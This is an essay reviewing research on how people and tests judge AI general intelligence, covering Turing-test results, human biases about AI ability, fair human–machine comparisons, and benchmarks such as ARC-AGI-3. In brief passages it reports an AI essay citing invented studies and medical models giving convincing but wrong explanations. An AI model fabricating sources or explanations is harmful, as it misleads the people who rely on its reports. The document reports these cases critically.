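Instructing GPT-4.5 to play a character doubled its score, although its knowledge and mathematical skill were the same in both columns. In the bottom two rows, judges took GPT-4o and ELIZA for human about equally often, even though GPT-4o can write programs and translate between dozens of languages, while ELIZA follows simple rules from the 1960s. A test of general capability should not give these two systems nearly equal scores.

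The judges' explanations fit this. They mostly mentioned the witness's writing style, its personality or the flow of the conversation, and seldom what it knew or how well it reasoned. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making humanlike mistakes and that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), also questions how well the test measures intelligence. Models could still pass when the researchers repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations, so the result does not depend entirely on judges being rushed.

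One could object that working out how to seem human is itself an ability, and that GPT-4.5 lacked it, so the researchers had to tell it how. Bergen partly agrees, saying that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that would take.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested the objection. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write instructions for playing a human. They then used those instructions in a Turing test in Finnish, adding only a rule that made each answer about as long as the human's. They expected the model to fail, since Finnish is rarer than English in training data and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. But of 36 judges, 17 picked the human, 16 picked the model and 3 were undecided.

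With so few judges, this is weaker evidence than the word "passed" suggests. Segersven and Henttonen counted a result as a pass if it did not differ significantly from chance, and a small sample can easily miss a real difference. Their figures are also compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time. The 178 judgments that the same people made after single questions are more persuasive, as 66 were right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. The model apparently no longer needed a researcher's instructions on how people talk.

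The Finnish judges were misled mainly by their own assumptions about how machines use slang, make typing errors and handle grammar. One judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer was casual, and the other recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge decided by style, citing a missing comma and a colloquial word form. Judgments based on language were wrong much more often than right. Judges did better than chance when they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, but those who did this ended up less confident.

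Segersven and Henttonen think the test measures whether someone can pass as a member of a particular social world. Sociologists have long run similar games between groups of people. In one of them, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns, but nobody would conclude from this that they lacked general intelligence. Since intelligent humans can also fail an imitation test, there is good reason not to treat a machine's failure as evidence against its intelligence.

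Results also vary with the test's format. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an earlier game in which over 1.5 million players chatted with one partner at a time for two minutes. They identified the partner correctly in 68% of all games but in only 60% of games against a bot. In a test with spoken dialogue, *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges were right about 73% of the time, so machines may still be recognizable by sound. A claim that AI "passes the Turing test" needs to specify the format, the judges and the instructions.

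### Guessing one ability from another

Outside the laboratory, people usually know when they are talking to a machine. They have seen it do a few things and have to guess what else it can do. This guess is close to a judgment of general intelligence, because it concerns how far success at one task carries over to others.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used trivia questions to study how people estimate the performance of human and AI partners. They recruited 203 American workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each participant answered 16 sets of 12 questions on art history, video games, cities or mathematics, and after each set estimated their own score and their partner's. The partner was another person for some participants and an AI system for the rest. The researchers matched the AI's accuracy to the humans'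 on each topic, and two thirds of the participants saw the true scores as they went along.

Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 and another person to beat them by 0.8. Feedback reduced the difference, but after 16 sets participants still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person.

Participants also knew that a person may be good at art history and bad at mathematics, but they expected an AI's abilities to be more closely linked. If the AI did badly on one topic, they marked it down on the others. When a weak AI disappointed them in the opening round, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates had already been too low. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. It does not fit the simple idea that people imagine machines as copies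 of humans.

The participants were wrong about their AI partner and slow to learn from feedback, but their starting assumption that its abilities would rise and fall together may have been reasonable. To match the human scores, the researchers chose language models separately for each topic, so the "AI" was a composite fitted to human strengths and weaknesses. The abilities of a single real system might rise and fall together.

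People seem to use humans as their model when they predict what an AI would choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants made choices in a series of decision problems and predicted what an AI would choose. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to the human choices than to the AI's actual choices.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe the habit with a simple formula. The difficulty that a person thinks a task has for an AI is

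λ × (its difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (its difficulty for the AI),

where λ lies between 0 and 1. Someone with a λ of 0 judges the machine entirely on its own terms, while someone with a λ of 1 assumes that whatever is hard for us is hard for it.

To see whether people do this, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each problem's difficulty for humans by the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the adults. It got roughly a fifth of the problems wrong at every level of human difficulty, including those that nearly everyone could do.

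The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's answers gave it about a 90% chance of being right on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. They overrated it on problems humans find easy and underrated it on problems humans find hard. Their estimates fell with difficulty only half as steeply as those of the 222 people who predicted a random person's answers, so they did not treat ChatGPT simply as another human. As in Kelly and colleagues' experiment, they expected the machine to do better than a person overall and to perform more evenly across problems.

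Current models would probably solve nearly all of these problems. But the finding is about how people reason, and it can apply to any system that does poorly on some tasks humans find easy.

### Whether easy mistakes cost more trust

By the same reasoning, failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of weakness than failing a hard one. If a strong student fails an easy problem 2% of the time and a weak student 20% of the time, a failure favours "weak student" by ten to one. If the figures for a hard problem are 60% and 90%, a failure favours "weak student" by only 1.5 to 1. This reasoning is sound for students but not for a machine like ChatGPT 3.5, whose failures on easy problems were no more revealing than its failures on hard ones.

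Dreyfuss and Raux showed participants one success or failure by ChatGPT and asked them to revise a prediction about a different problem. They estimated that failure on a typical easy problem reduced participants' confidence by about 5 percentage points more than failure on a typical hard one. Difficulty mattered more after a success, when solving a hard problem raised confidence by about 13 points more than solving an easy one. Judging a machine by the difficulty of the problems it solves or fails can therefore lead people to credit it with too much as well as too little.

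Their field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice and sometimes answers the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is useless, but a person might misunderstand the question that way. An answer about baby food is just as useless and much stranger. The researchers collected pairs of real answers that parents had rated as equally useless but unequally reasonable, and showed either the more reasonable or the stranger answers to 905 current or expecting parents. Trust fell 75% further after the strange answers. When offered a link to either the chatbot or some parenting articles, 39% of the people who had seen strange answers chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

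Only 1.3% of one group and 3.3% of the other went on to use Dewey, about 6 people and 15 people, so the effect on actual use is very uncertain. The parents' reaction may also have been reasonable. Dewey was accurate most of the time, but they had seen only its errors, and a strange error can be a sign that more are coming. To call the reaction a bias, one would have to show that strange errors don't predict later ones in systems like this.

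The best check on the claim is a preregistered experiment, in which the researchers published their hypotheses before collecting data. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 American adults watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams from written prompts. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth $0.50 if the tool succeeded. The bids are a good measure of reliance because overbidding costs money.

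More errors reduced the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy tasks bid about one cent less than people who had seen errors on hard ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. On a separate questionnaire, errors on easy tasks did reduce people's general expectations of AI significantly more than errors on hard tasks. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy tasks than after five on hard ones.

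This result is compatible with Dreyfuss and Raux's, although it looks like a failure to replicate it. If an easy error reduces someone's estimate of success by an extra 5 percentage points, a chance at $0.50 is worth 2.5 cents less to them, but Anthis and colleagues designed their study to detect differences of about 5 cents. Their diagrams also had only three to seven boxes, whereas the school problems ranged from ones everybody solved to ones over 90% of adults got wrong. Easy errors probably lower people's expectations of success somewhat more than hard errors do, but nobody has yet shown a large effect on what people do.

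Anthis and colleagues also suggest that people may not mind inhuman patterns of error that they can learn. We rely on calculators, for example, because we know what to expect from them.

François Chollet's rule for ARC-AGI is that AGI will have arrived when no task is easy for people and hard for AI. Under this rule, failures on tasks that people find easy carry special weight, as they did for Dreyfuss and Raux's participants. That weight is justified if such failures predict failures on other tasks, but they did not for ChatGPT 3.5 on school mathematics.

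### Crediting machines with too much

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether a human-like presentation makes people's guesses worse. They sorted mathematics problems into a "blue" set, on which humans did better than ChatGPT (78% against 66%), and a "green" set, on which ChatGPT did better (66% against 23%). Over 60 rounds, 117 participants chose whether a human or the AI should attempt each problem and saw whether the attempt succeeded.

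For half the participants, the AI had a name, was described in the active voice, and gave answers that appeared as if it were typing them. The others saw a neutral "black box". At the end, 34% of the first group handed every problem to the AI, compared with 15% of the second, and 55% of the first group found the best policy, compared with 73% of the second. The groups were small, so 34% and 15% are only about 20 and 9 people. Still, this is a clear case of human-likeness leading people to overestimate a machine. The people it misled seem to have reasoned that anything able to beat people at hard problems must also beat them at easy ones.

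Videos about language models had a related effect on beliefs about machine minds. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three five-minute videos, or none. The videos shared a narrator, an introduction and an explanation of how language models learn from data, but one presented the models as machines, one as tools and one as companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far such models possess each of 40 mental capacities.

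The companion video raised the average rating from 2.40 to 2.76. Ratings for cognitive capacities, such as knowing and remembering things, rose from 4.47 to 5.00, and ratings for emotional capacities rose from 1.62 to 2.15. Bodily capacities, such as feeling tired, stayed near the bottom of the scale. The researchers found the same result when they left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, and again nine months later with 604 new participants, who rated ten of the capacities.

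Some of these ratings are not clearly over-attribution, since a language model does perform computations. But the models were the same whichever five-minute video people watched, so the presentation changed their beliefs without any new evidence of ability. The change was modest, and even after the companion video most people rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale.

Believing that a machine has more of a mind did not make people trust it more. In the original experiment, viewers of the companion video trusted the models' outputs less than viewers of the tool video did. In the follow-up, participants answered factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot, and they agreed with it 74% to 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen. However, the machine video made people more wary of answers that contradicted themselves.

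The follow-up also reports that the average rating for cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 between November 2024 and August 2025, while language models were improving. This comparison covers only the capacities that both groups rated. The AI effect would predict such a drop, but people could also have given lower ratings because they had used chatbots more and noticed their faults. The researchers suggest familiarity as a possible reason. The two groups also contained different people, which could explain some of the difference.

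### Prior opinions, and the missing test of experts

People's existing views of AI may determine how they judge its work. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked participants to rate the logic of two essays on the same topic, one by an AI and one by a person, without telling them which was which. Participants who preferred the human essay tended to say that AI is weak at logic and depth, while those who preferred the AI essay praised AI's clear structure. The second group also praised the AI essay for citing studies, though the AI had invented them.

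Cun and colleagues conclude that preconceptions shaped the ratings, but their design does not establish this. About nine in ten participants recognised the AI essay, but there was only one pair of essays, and the human one may have been better argued. Participants also gave their opinion of AI writing in the same session as their ratings, so a poor essay may have caused the low opinion. A more informative experiment would show everyone the same essay and tell half of them that a person wrote it. Any difference in the ratings could then come only from the label.

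None of these experiments tested whether experts change their criteria after a machine succeeds, which is what people usually mean when they accuse critics of moving the goalposts. The participants were mostly students and online volunteers. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues screened out people with specialised knowledge of computing, and Jones and Bergen left testing expert judges to future work.

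Researchers could test whether AI specialists discount a task as evidence of general intelligence once a machine succeeds at it. They could ask specialists to rate how strongly success at various tasks would indicate general intelligence, tell a random half of them about a machine's unpublished success at one task, and then ask everyone to rate the tasks again. Ratings might drop among those who heard the news because of prejudice, or because they guessed that the machine used a shortcut. So the researchers should also tell some of them how the machine did it. If ratings fell as far when the method was general as when it was a trick, prejudice would be the likelier explanation.

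## Experiments that compare models with humans

Researchers can give people and machines the same task and compare the scores, instead of asking people what they think of machines. The scores depend on what the researchers told each side, how much practice they allowed and what form the answers had to take, so the comparison is less objective than it looks. Psychologists who study infants and animals have dealt with this problem for decades, and some of them think AI researchers have been slow to learn from their experience.

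### Lessons from infants and chimpanzees

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that a machine, like an infant, may fail a test because of some obstacle and not because it lacks the ability. In his example, babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry that they will fall. This could be because they don't know unsupported objects fall, or because their hands are clumsy. Psychologists therefore showed infants puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them.

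Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to speak, but this might be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since he failed even though he didn't have to speak, Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

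Firestone draws three rules for fair tests from research on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. One is to give the machine human limitations, because a classifier reads every pixel of an image file and human eyes miss some of that detail. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a classifier call a cat a dog, and some researchers took this as proof that machines process images in a completely different way from us. In one experiment, researchers altered pictures to fool classifiers that viewed them through a model of the retina. The necessary changes gave a cat doglike features, and people who saw it briefly also called it a dog.

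Another rule is to test people under the machine's limitations. Some classifiers confidently label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person would describe one such picture as grey bars on a swirling background, but the classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made participants choose from such labels, the participants agreed with the machine more often than chance.

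Finally, researchers may need to give models and people different versions of the task, just as psychologists reward rats with water and students with money. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply when the patch is smaller than some critical size. Neural networks' accuracy declined gradually on patches chosen through experiments on people, which seemed to show a basic difference. When Funke and colleagues instead chose patches by running the equivalent experiment on networks, the networks' accuracy dropped sharply too.

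These cases make the differences between people and networks look smaller, but the differences remain. Agreeing with a machine more often than chance is a weak kind of similarity, and people and networks still needed different patches.

Firestone also gives an example of a difference he thinks is real. Nine networks learned to judge whether two shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other, but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. None of his three rules could explain this away. A year later, though, Funke and colleagues reported that another standard network had learned to tell same from different. The failure was real, but limited to those nine networks and the way they were trained.

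### An inflated picture of people

A comparison can also misjudge the humans. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, Buckner (2021) applies his idea of anthropofabulation to four common criticisms of neural networks: that they need too much data, that specially altered images fool them, that nobody can see how they reach their decisions, and that they exploit loopholes in their rewards instead of solving the problem. He replies in general that people have many of the same faults.

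Models seem to need far more data than people do. A standard collection for training image classifiers contains 14 million labelled pictures, while people can apparently learn a new handwritten character from a single example. Buckner argues that human learning involves more examples than people commonly suppose. A child who plays with one cup sees it from hundreds of angles, so counting the cup as one example understates how much data the child receives.

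This argument works better for cups than for Go. By Buckner's own figures, AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, whereas Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. That ratio of at least 2,000 to 1 would stay large even if we also counted games that Lee studied or imagined. Overestimating people can exaggerate the difference between them and models, but the difference is still real.

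Buckner's point about opacity is stronger, because people often cannot explain their own decisions either. If opacity ruled out intelligence, people would not count as intelligent. Opacity may still be a good reason not to rely on a machine, even if it does not show that the machine lacks intelligence.

### Two ways to underrate a language model

In a March 2026 article in *Computational Linguistics*, Millière and Rathkopf apply similar reasoning to language models. They describe two biases, which they call auxiliary oversight and mechanistic chauvinism.

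Auxiliary oversight means concluding from a failed test that a model lacks an ability, without considering what else the test required. Millière and Rathkopf discuss three kinds of obstacle:

- **Task demands** are extra requirements of the test, such as understanding an oddly worded question or answering in a particular format.
- **Limits on computation** arise because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of work for each word or part of a word that it writes. If it has to answer in one word, it may have too little room to work the problem out.
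- **Interference** occurs when a model contains a method that works, but another process inside it overrides the result.

Researchers have observed interference in a small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained the network to add numbers, with sums wrapping around at 113 as hours do at 12 on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new sums, even while a general method was forming inside it. When the researchers kept only the part of the output that came from this method, the answers to new sums improved.

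Mechanistic chauvinism affects how researchers interpret a model's successes. When they discover that a model matches human performance by a different method, they conclude that its ability is not real, without evidence that its method is less general than ours. Nanda's network added numbers by turning them into rotations and combining them using trigonometry. Children don't add this way, but the method works for every pair of numbers on the circle.

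A low score for resemblance to humans can also mislead. Brain-Score rates how closely a machine's behaviour and internal activity match those of brains. Firestone remarks that a small child would almost certainly do badly on it, despite having a real human brain.

Neither bias is common enough to assume in every case, so a researcher who suspects one has to show that it is present. Three disputes about language models illustrate how to do this.

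### Grammar: asking a model or measuring its probabilities

A researcher can test a language model's grasp of grammar by asking it which of two sentences is more correct, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and the ungrammatical "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The researcher can also check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability, since such models learn to estimate the probability of text.

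In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested 13 openly available models both by asking them a question directly and by comparing the probabilities they gave to sentences. The models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. To answer the direct question, a model had to reply "1" or "2", so it had to follow the instruction and connect a numeral with a sentence. The models generally did better when Hu and Frank compared probabilities, and two families of models did barely better than guessing when asked directly.

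Hu and Frank expected such obstacles to hurt weaker models more, just as a confusing question hurts a four-year-old more than an adult. They found this pattern for grammar, though the statistical evidence was weak (p = 0.046), and more clearly for predicting the last word of a passage. Smaller models also lost more when they had to produce the answer to a number puzzle instead of choosing it from a list. The pattern was not statistically significant for questions that invite a wrong intuitive answer.

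They also tested one model at ten points during its training. On number puzzles and word prediction, the tests with fewer demands revealed the ability earlier. So when a model seems to acquire an ability depends partly on the test.

Hu and Frank argue that they did not simply make the tests easier, because removing a demand is different from lowering the difficulty. In an arithmetic test, for example, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while turning the sums into stories adds a reading task.

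The dispute matters because other linguists had drawn harsh conclusions from asking models whether sentences were grammatical. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues reported in 2023 that three language models judged grammar inaccurately and tended to answer yes. A defender of that method can point out that the human participants answered questions too, and that preferring one sentence of a pair demonstrates less ability than recognising a bad sentence on its own.

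Both sides have a point because they measure different abilities. Probabilities show whether a model is sensitive to grammar, and questions show whether it can use that sensitivity to make a judgment on request. A model that fails when asked may still be sensitive to grammar, just as young children can notice an odd sentence without being able to say what is wrong with it. But the failure also matters, because general intelligence requires using what one knows. The gap between the two measures mostly shrinks as models grow, so it probably matters little for the largest models of 2026.

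### Nested sentences: practice for people but not for models

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", one clause sits inside another. A reader has to match "keys" with "are" and, in between, "man" with "holds". Many linguists consider the ability to process such nesting a hallmark of human language.

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested whether an Italian network could match nouns and verbs in number when one noun-verb pair was nested inside another. A similar, earlier English network had tracked singular and plural over long distances mainly with two of its 1,300 units, which suggested that it could handle only one long-distance match at a time. The Italian network handled the outer pair but did worse than chance on the inner pair when other words separated its noun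 from its verb. Italian speakers also found the inner pair harder, but they stayed above chance.

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to English and to four versions of GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Without "near the cabinet", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb. With such a phrase added, they scored below chance when "man" stood between two plural nouns, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". A score below chance means that the models systematically favored the wrong form, "hold", rather than guessing.

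Andrew Lampinen (2024), in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, noticed that the comparison was uneven because the people had received instructions and training before the test and the models had not. He gave a much larger model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, a short prompt with some examples, far less material than the human training. Chinchilla then did better than the people had, and also handled sentences with deeper nesting than they had faced. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may not have been above chance on the hardest sentences when they first saw them.

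The examples may have taught the model something it did not know, but the training may have done the same for the human participants. Anyone who credits the trained people with the ability should therefore also credit the prompted model. The model also succeeded with deeper nesting, which makes it unlikely that it was only copying the pattern of its examples.

Lampinen's result does not show that GPT-2 already had the ability, because Chinchilla is many times larger and GPT-2 might have failed with the same prompt. The earlier experiments are still good evidence of how those models behaved without help, but they could not support the contrast with humans in the 2021 title.

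### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

In one kind of analogy problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the task is to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves forward by one. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 university students on most problems of this kind, and concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

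Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on the usual order of the alphabet, which appears often in its training data. So Damian Hodel and Jevin West put the letters in a new order in *Response* (2023).

It begins with x y l k w b f z t n and later contains q a h v g m u.

Suppose that q a h v becomes q a h m in this alphabet. What should k w b f become?

1. Compare the first two strings. Only the last letter changes, from v to m.
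2. Find these letters in the new alphabet. The order there is v, g, m, so the last letter has moved forward by two places.
3. Apply the same rule to k w b f. The letters after f are z and t, so f becomes t.

The answer is k w b t. The rule is nearly as simple as in the ordinary alphabet, but knowing that m follows l no longer helps.

GPT-3 and GPT-4 did much worse on such problems. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran the largest version of the test, with 28 shuffled alphabets and others made of symbols. On simple problems, their 263 participants did well in every alphabet, while the scores of three GPT models dropped sharply. On more complicated problems, both did poorly even in the ordinary alphabet, so the gap was smaller.

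In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had answered an earlier round of this criticism by arguing that the shuffled-alphabet problems required counting positions in a list, which language models were known to do badly. To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run computer code to look up the letters' positions. It then did about as well as people. On the problems that involved moving two places, it got 50% right (30 of 60), while people averaged 51.5%. A second new alphabet gave nearly the same results, so the model had probably not seen the answers in training.

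The experiment by Webb and colleagues is a good example of naming an obstacle and removing it, but it removed two at once. They told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code reasoned at length before answering. The improvement may therefore have come partly from the longer reasoning. Testing a version that could reason at length but not run code would have separated the two explanations.

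Lewis and Mitchell also tested the counting explanation by asking the models for the letter before or after a given letter in each new alphabet. The models were usually right, so difficulty with counting is a poor explanation for failures on problems that need only one step, though it could still explain failures on problems that need two.

Even when it could run code, GPT-4 got nine out of ten problems of one type wrong, because it treated the letters as one place apart without running code to check. Webb and colleagues see this as further evidence that counting was the difficulty. But realising that the distance matters is part of understanding the analogy, so the error also supports their critics.

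This argument mostly does not hold for later models. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five recent models 1,200 problems each from Webb's version of the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 99.17% right when the rule involved one place and 97.33% when it involved two. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, got 58.67% on the one-place problems and 29.50% on the harder two-place problems, where the human average was 51.5%. The other three models scored between 62% and 91%.

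Whether language models can do these analogies therefore depends on the model. GPT-5.4's success does not show whether GPT-3 was reasoning in 2023, because they are different systems, but it does show that the early failures were not a permanent limit of the technology.

The human average of 51.5% came from 97 online volunteers who earned $3 for up to ten minutes' work. We don't conclude from this score that people can't reason by analogy, because we assume that some of the volunteers were hurrying or had misunderstood the task. We should be equally careful about drawing that conclusion from a model's similar score.

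### GPT-6 Astra with and without its memory

The same issue arises for GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026. ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of François Chollet's puzzle series, puts the player in an unfamiliar game without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. In the spring, models scored under 1%.

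The difference lies mainly in what the model could remember. In the standard set-up, it carried forward only the notes that it had chosen to write down. In the other set-up, the software also kept its reasoning state, meaning the hidden working from its earlier moves, and condensed long sessions so that the model could continue from them. The headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, so they are not quite like for like. The full results are:

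| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Reasoning state kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of effort made almost no difference to the model's score when it kept its reasoning state, but when it had only its notes, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The model was also faster when it kept its state, and it used about half as much text on games that it solved both ways. In the standard set-up, it had probably spent much of its effort working things out again.

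ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives two reasons for the standard set-up: it treats every company's model alike, and a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Equal treatment is a good reason to use the set-up for ranking models, but the second reason is more doubtful as a justification for using it to test general intelligence. A person who lost all memory after each move and had to rely on notes would probably do badly at these games too, and we would attribute this to the memory loss rather than to a lack of general intelligence.

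The scores with the reasoning state preserved are the fairer ones for comparing Astra with humans, because the human players kept their memories. The preserved state contains only the model's own earlier work. ARC Prize cannot inspect it, which makes the result harder to interpret, but nobody inspected the players' memories either. These scores are also closer to what a user gets, if the product preserves the state the same way. OpenAI gives the 99.9% figure in its launch announcement.

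The 62.7% figure is still useful as a measure of how well Astra can continue from its own written notes. That ability matters when one AI agent hands a task to another, or when a job outlasts the memory that the software preserves. But presenting the figure as a measure of Astra's ability to explore and learn new games would be misleading.

A third set-up let Astra write and run its own code, which it used to build maze solvers and other tools for particular games. Human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Memory is different from these tools because every human player had their own.

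The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Because this excludes players who didn't finish the level, the baseline if anything overstates how efficient people are. Astra, run at maximum effort with its state kept, used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions than models, and it acknowledges that Astra's results contradicted this.

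### Right answers for the wrong reasons

So far the main risk has been underrating a machine, but matching scores can also hide important differences. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Edoardo Loru and colleagues (2025) had six language models judge the reliability of news outlets. They compared the results with expert ratings and with the judgments of ordinary people who followed the same procedure of choosing criteria, looking up content and giving reasons. The models largely agreed with the experts but used different criteria from the ordinary people. Loru and colleagues suspect that the models relied heavily on word associations where a person would consider the context.

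A method isn't worse just because it is different, and assuming that it is would be mechanistic chauvinism. The criteria a model names may also not be the ones that determined its verdict, but this is a problem with people too. The finding matters because the models' judgments were politically lopsided and the models tended to confuse a reliable style with reliable content. If so, they are likely to misjudge polished sites that publish falsehoods, and their high agreement with experts would not reveal this if the sample contained few such sites.

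*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu et al., 2025) tested six leading models on six medical benchmarks, many of whose questions come with an image such as a scan. The models often chose the correct answer even without the image. They also switched answers after trivial changes to the question, and gave convincing but wrong explanations.

A model that answers correctly without the scan may be making a reasonable guess from the patient's age and symptoms, as a doctor often can. But we then learn little from the score about whether the model can read scans, which a hospital might want to know. A better test would replace the scan with one that points to a different diagnosis and check whether the answer changes.

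The models could succeed on the test without the ability it was meant to measure, and no obstacle in these failures kept them from showing that ability. A researcher who worries only about being unfair to machines would miss this problem.

### Why Raven's matrices may mean something else for a machine

In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test, test-takers see a grid of patterns with one piece missing and choose the piece that completes it. Few jobs require this skill, but as with the bar exam, the test is useful because people who do well on it tend to have other abilities too.

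*Language models and psychological sciences*, a 2023 review, calls the matrices test a "gold standard" and lists variations of it among the tests that GPT-4 and Claude 2 completed within the normal human range. However, a normal score does not show that a model has the other abilities that usually go with such a score in humans. To establish that, researchers would have to check whether models that do better at matrices also do better on tests of other abilities.

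The closest evidence comes from digit puzzles that Webb and colleagues based on Raven's test. According to *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, GPT-3 largely surpassed people on them. The missing entry was always in the bottom right corner. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position, people did as well as before, but the GPT models' scores fell sharply. Replacing the digits with other symbols made little difference to people's scores or the models'.

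A person who could fill the bottom right corner of a puzzle could nearly always fill another position, while those models often could not. The models had not merely memorised digits, since what they had learned carried over to new symbols, but their method depended on where the gap was. One possible reason is that they produce text from left to right, so a gap at the end is a natural continuation and a gap in the middle is not. If so, failing to fill a gap in the middle would not prove poor reasoning. But a high score on the original puzzles would still support different predictions for people and for those models.

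Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) argue in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* that five human-centred assumptions hold back research on language models, including the use of benchmarks designed for humans. Abandoning these tests entirely would be a mistake, because they are often the only ones with good human data. But researchers need new evidence of what a human test predicts about machines before using it to measure their general intelligence.

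### When a failure or a success counts

A failure is evidence that an ability is missing if it remains after researchers have removed the obstacles most likely to explain it. People and machines should have comparable instructions, practice and memory unless there is a good reason for a difference. If the score rises when an obstacle is removed, as Astra's did, the original failure was weak evidence. It is special pleading to keep suggesting untested obstacles when performance stays poor, as Nim's grasp of grammar did.

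Help given during a test must not supply the ability being tested. One way to check is to give the same help to a system known to lack that ability. A calculator would let almost any system pass an arithmetic test, but a list of letter positions would not let a simple lookup program solve new analogies, so the model still has to do most of the reasoning.

A model's success on a test does not show that it has an ability if it still scores well when something the ability requires is removed, such as the scan it is asked to diagnose. The success is also weak evidence if the score drops sharply after a change that should not matter to anyone with the ability, such as moving the gap in a grid, unless the change introduced a new difficulty. An unfamiliar method is a reason to run these checks, but the method alone does not show whether the model has the ability.

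## Formal definitions and scores of general intelligence

Even a fair test measures only one ability. To judge general intelligence, researchers also have to decide which abilities count, what to compare the scores with and how to combine them. Some have tried to define general intelligence without mentioning humans, while others have deliberately built the human pattern of abilities into their definitions.

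### What the first users of "AGI" meant

Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, from an article about military technology, required a system to rival the human brain in complexity as well as usefulness. The complexity requirement concerns inner workings and now looks unnecessary. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* points out that today's language models succeed without learning the way humans do.

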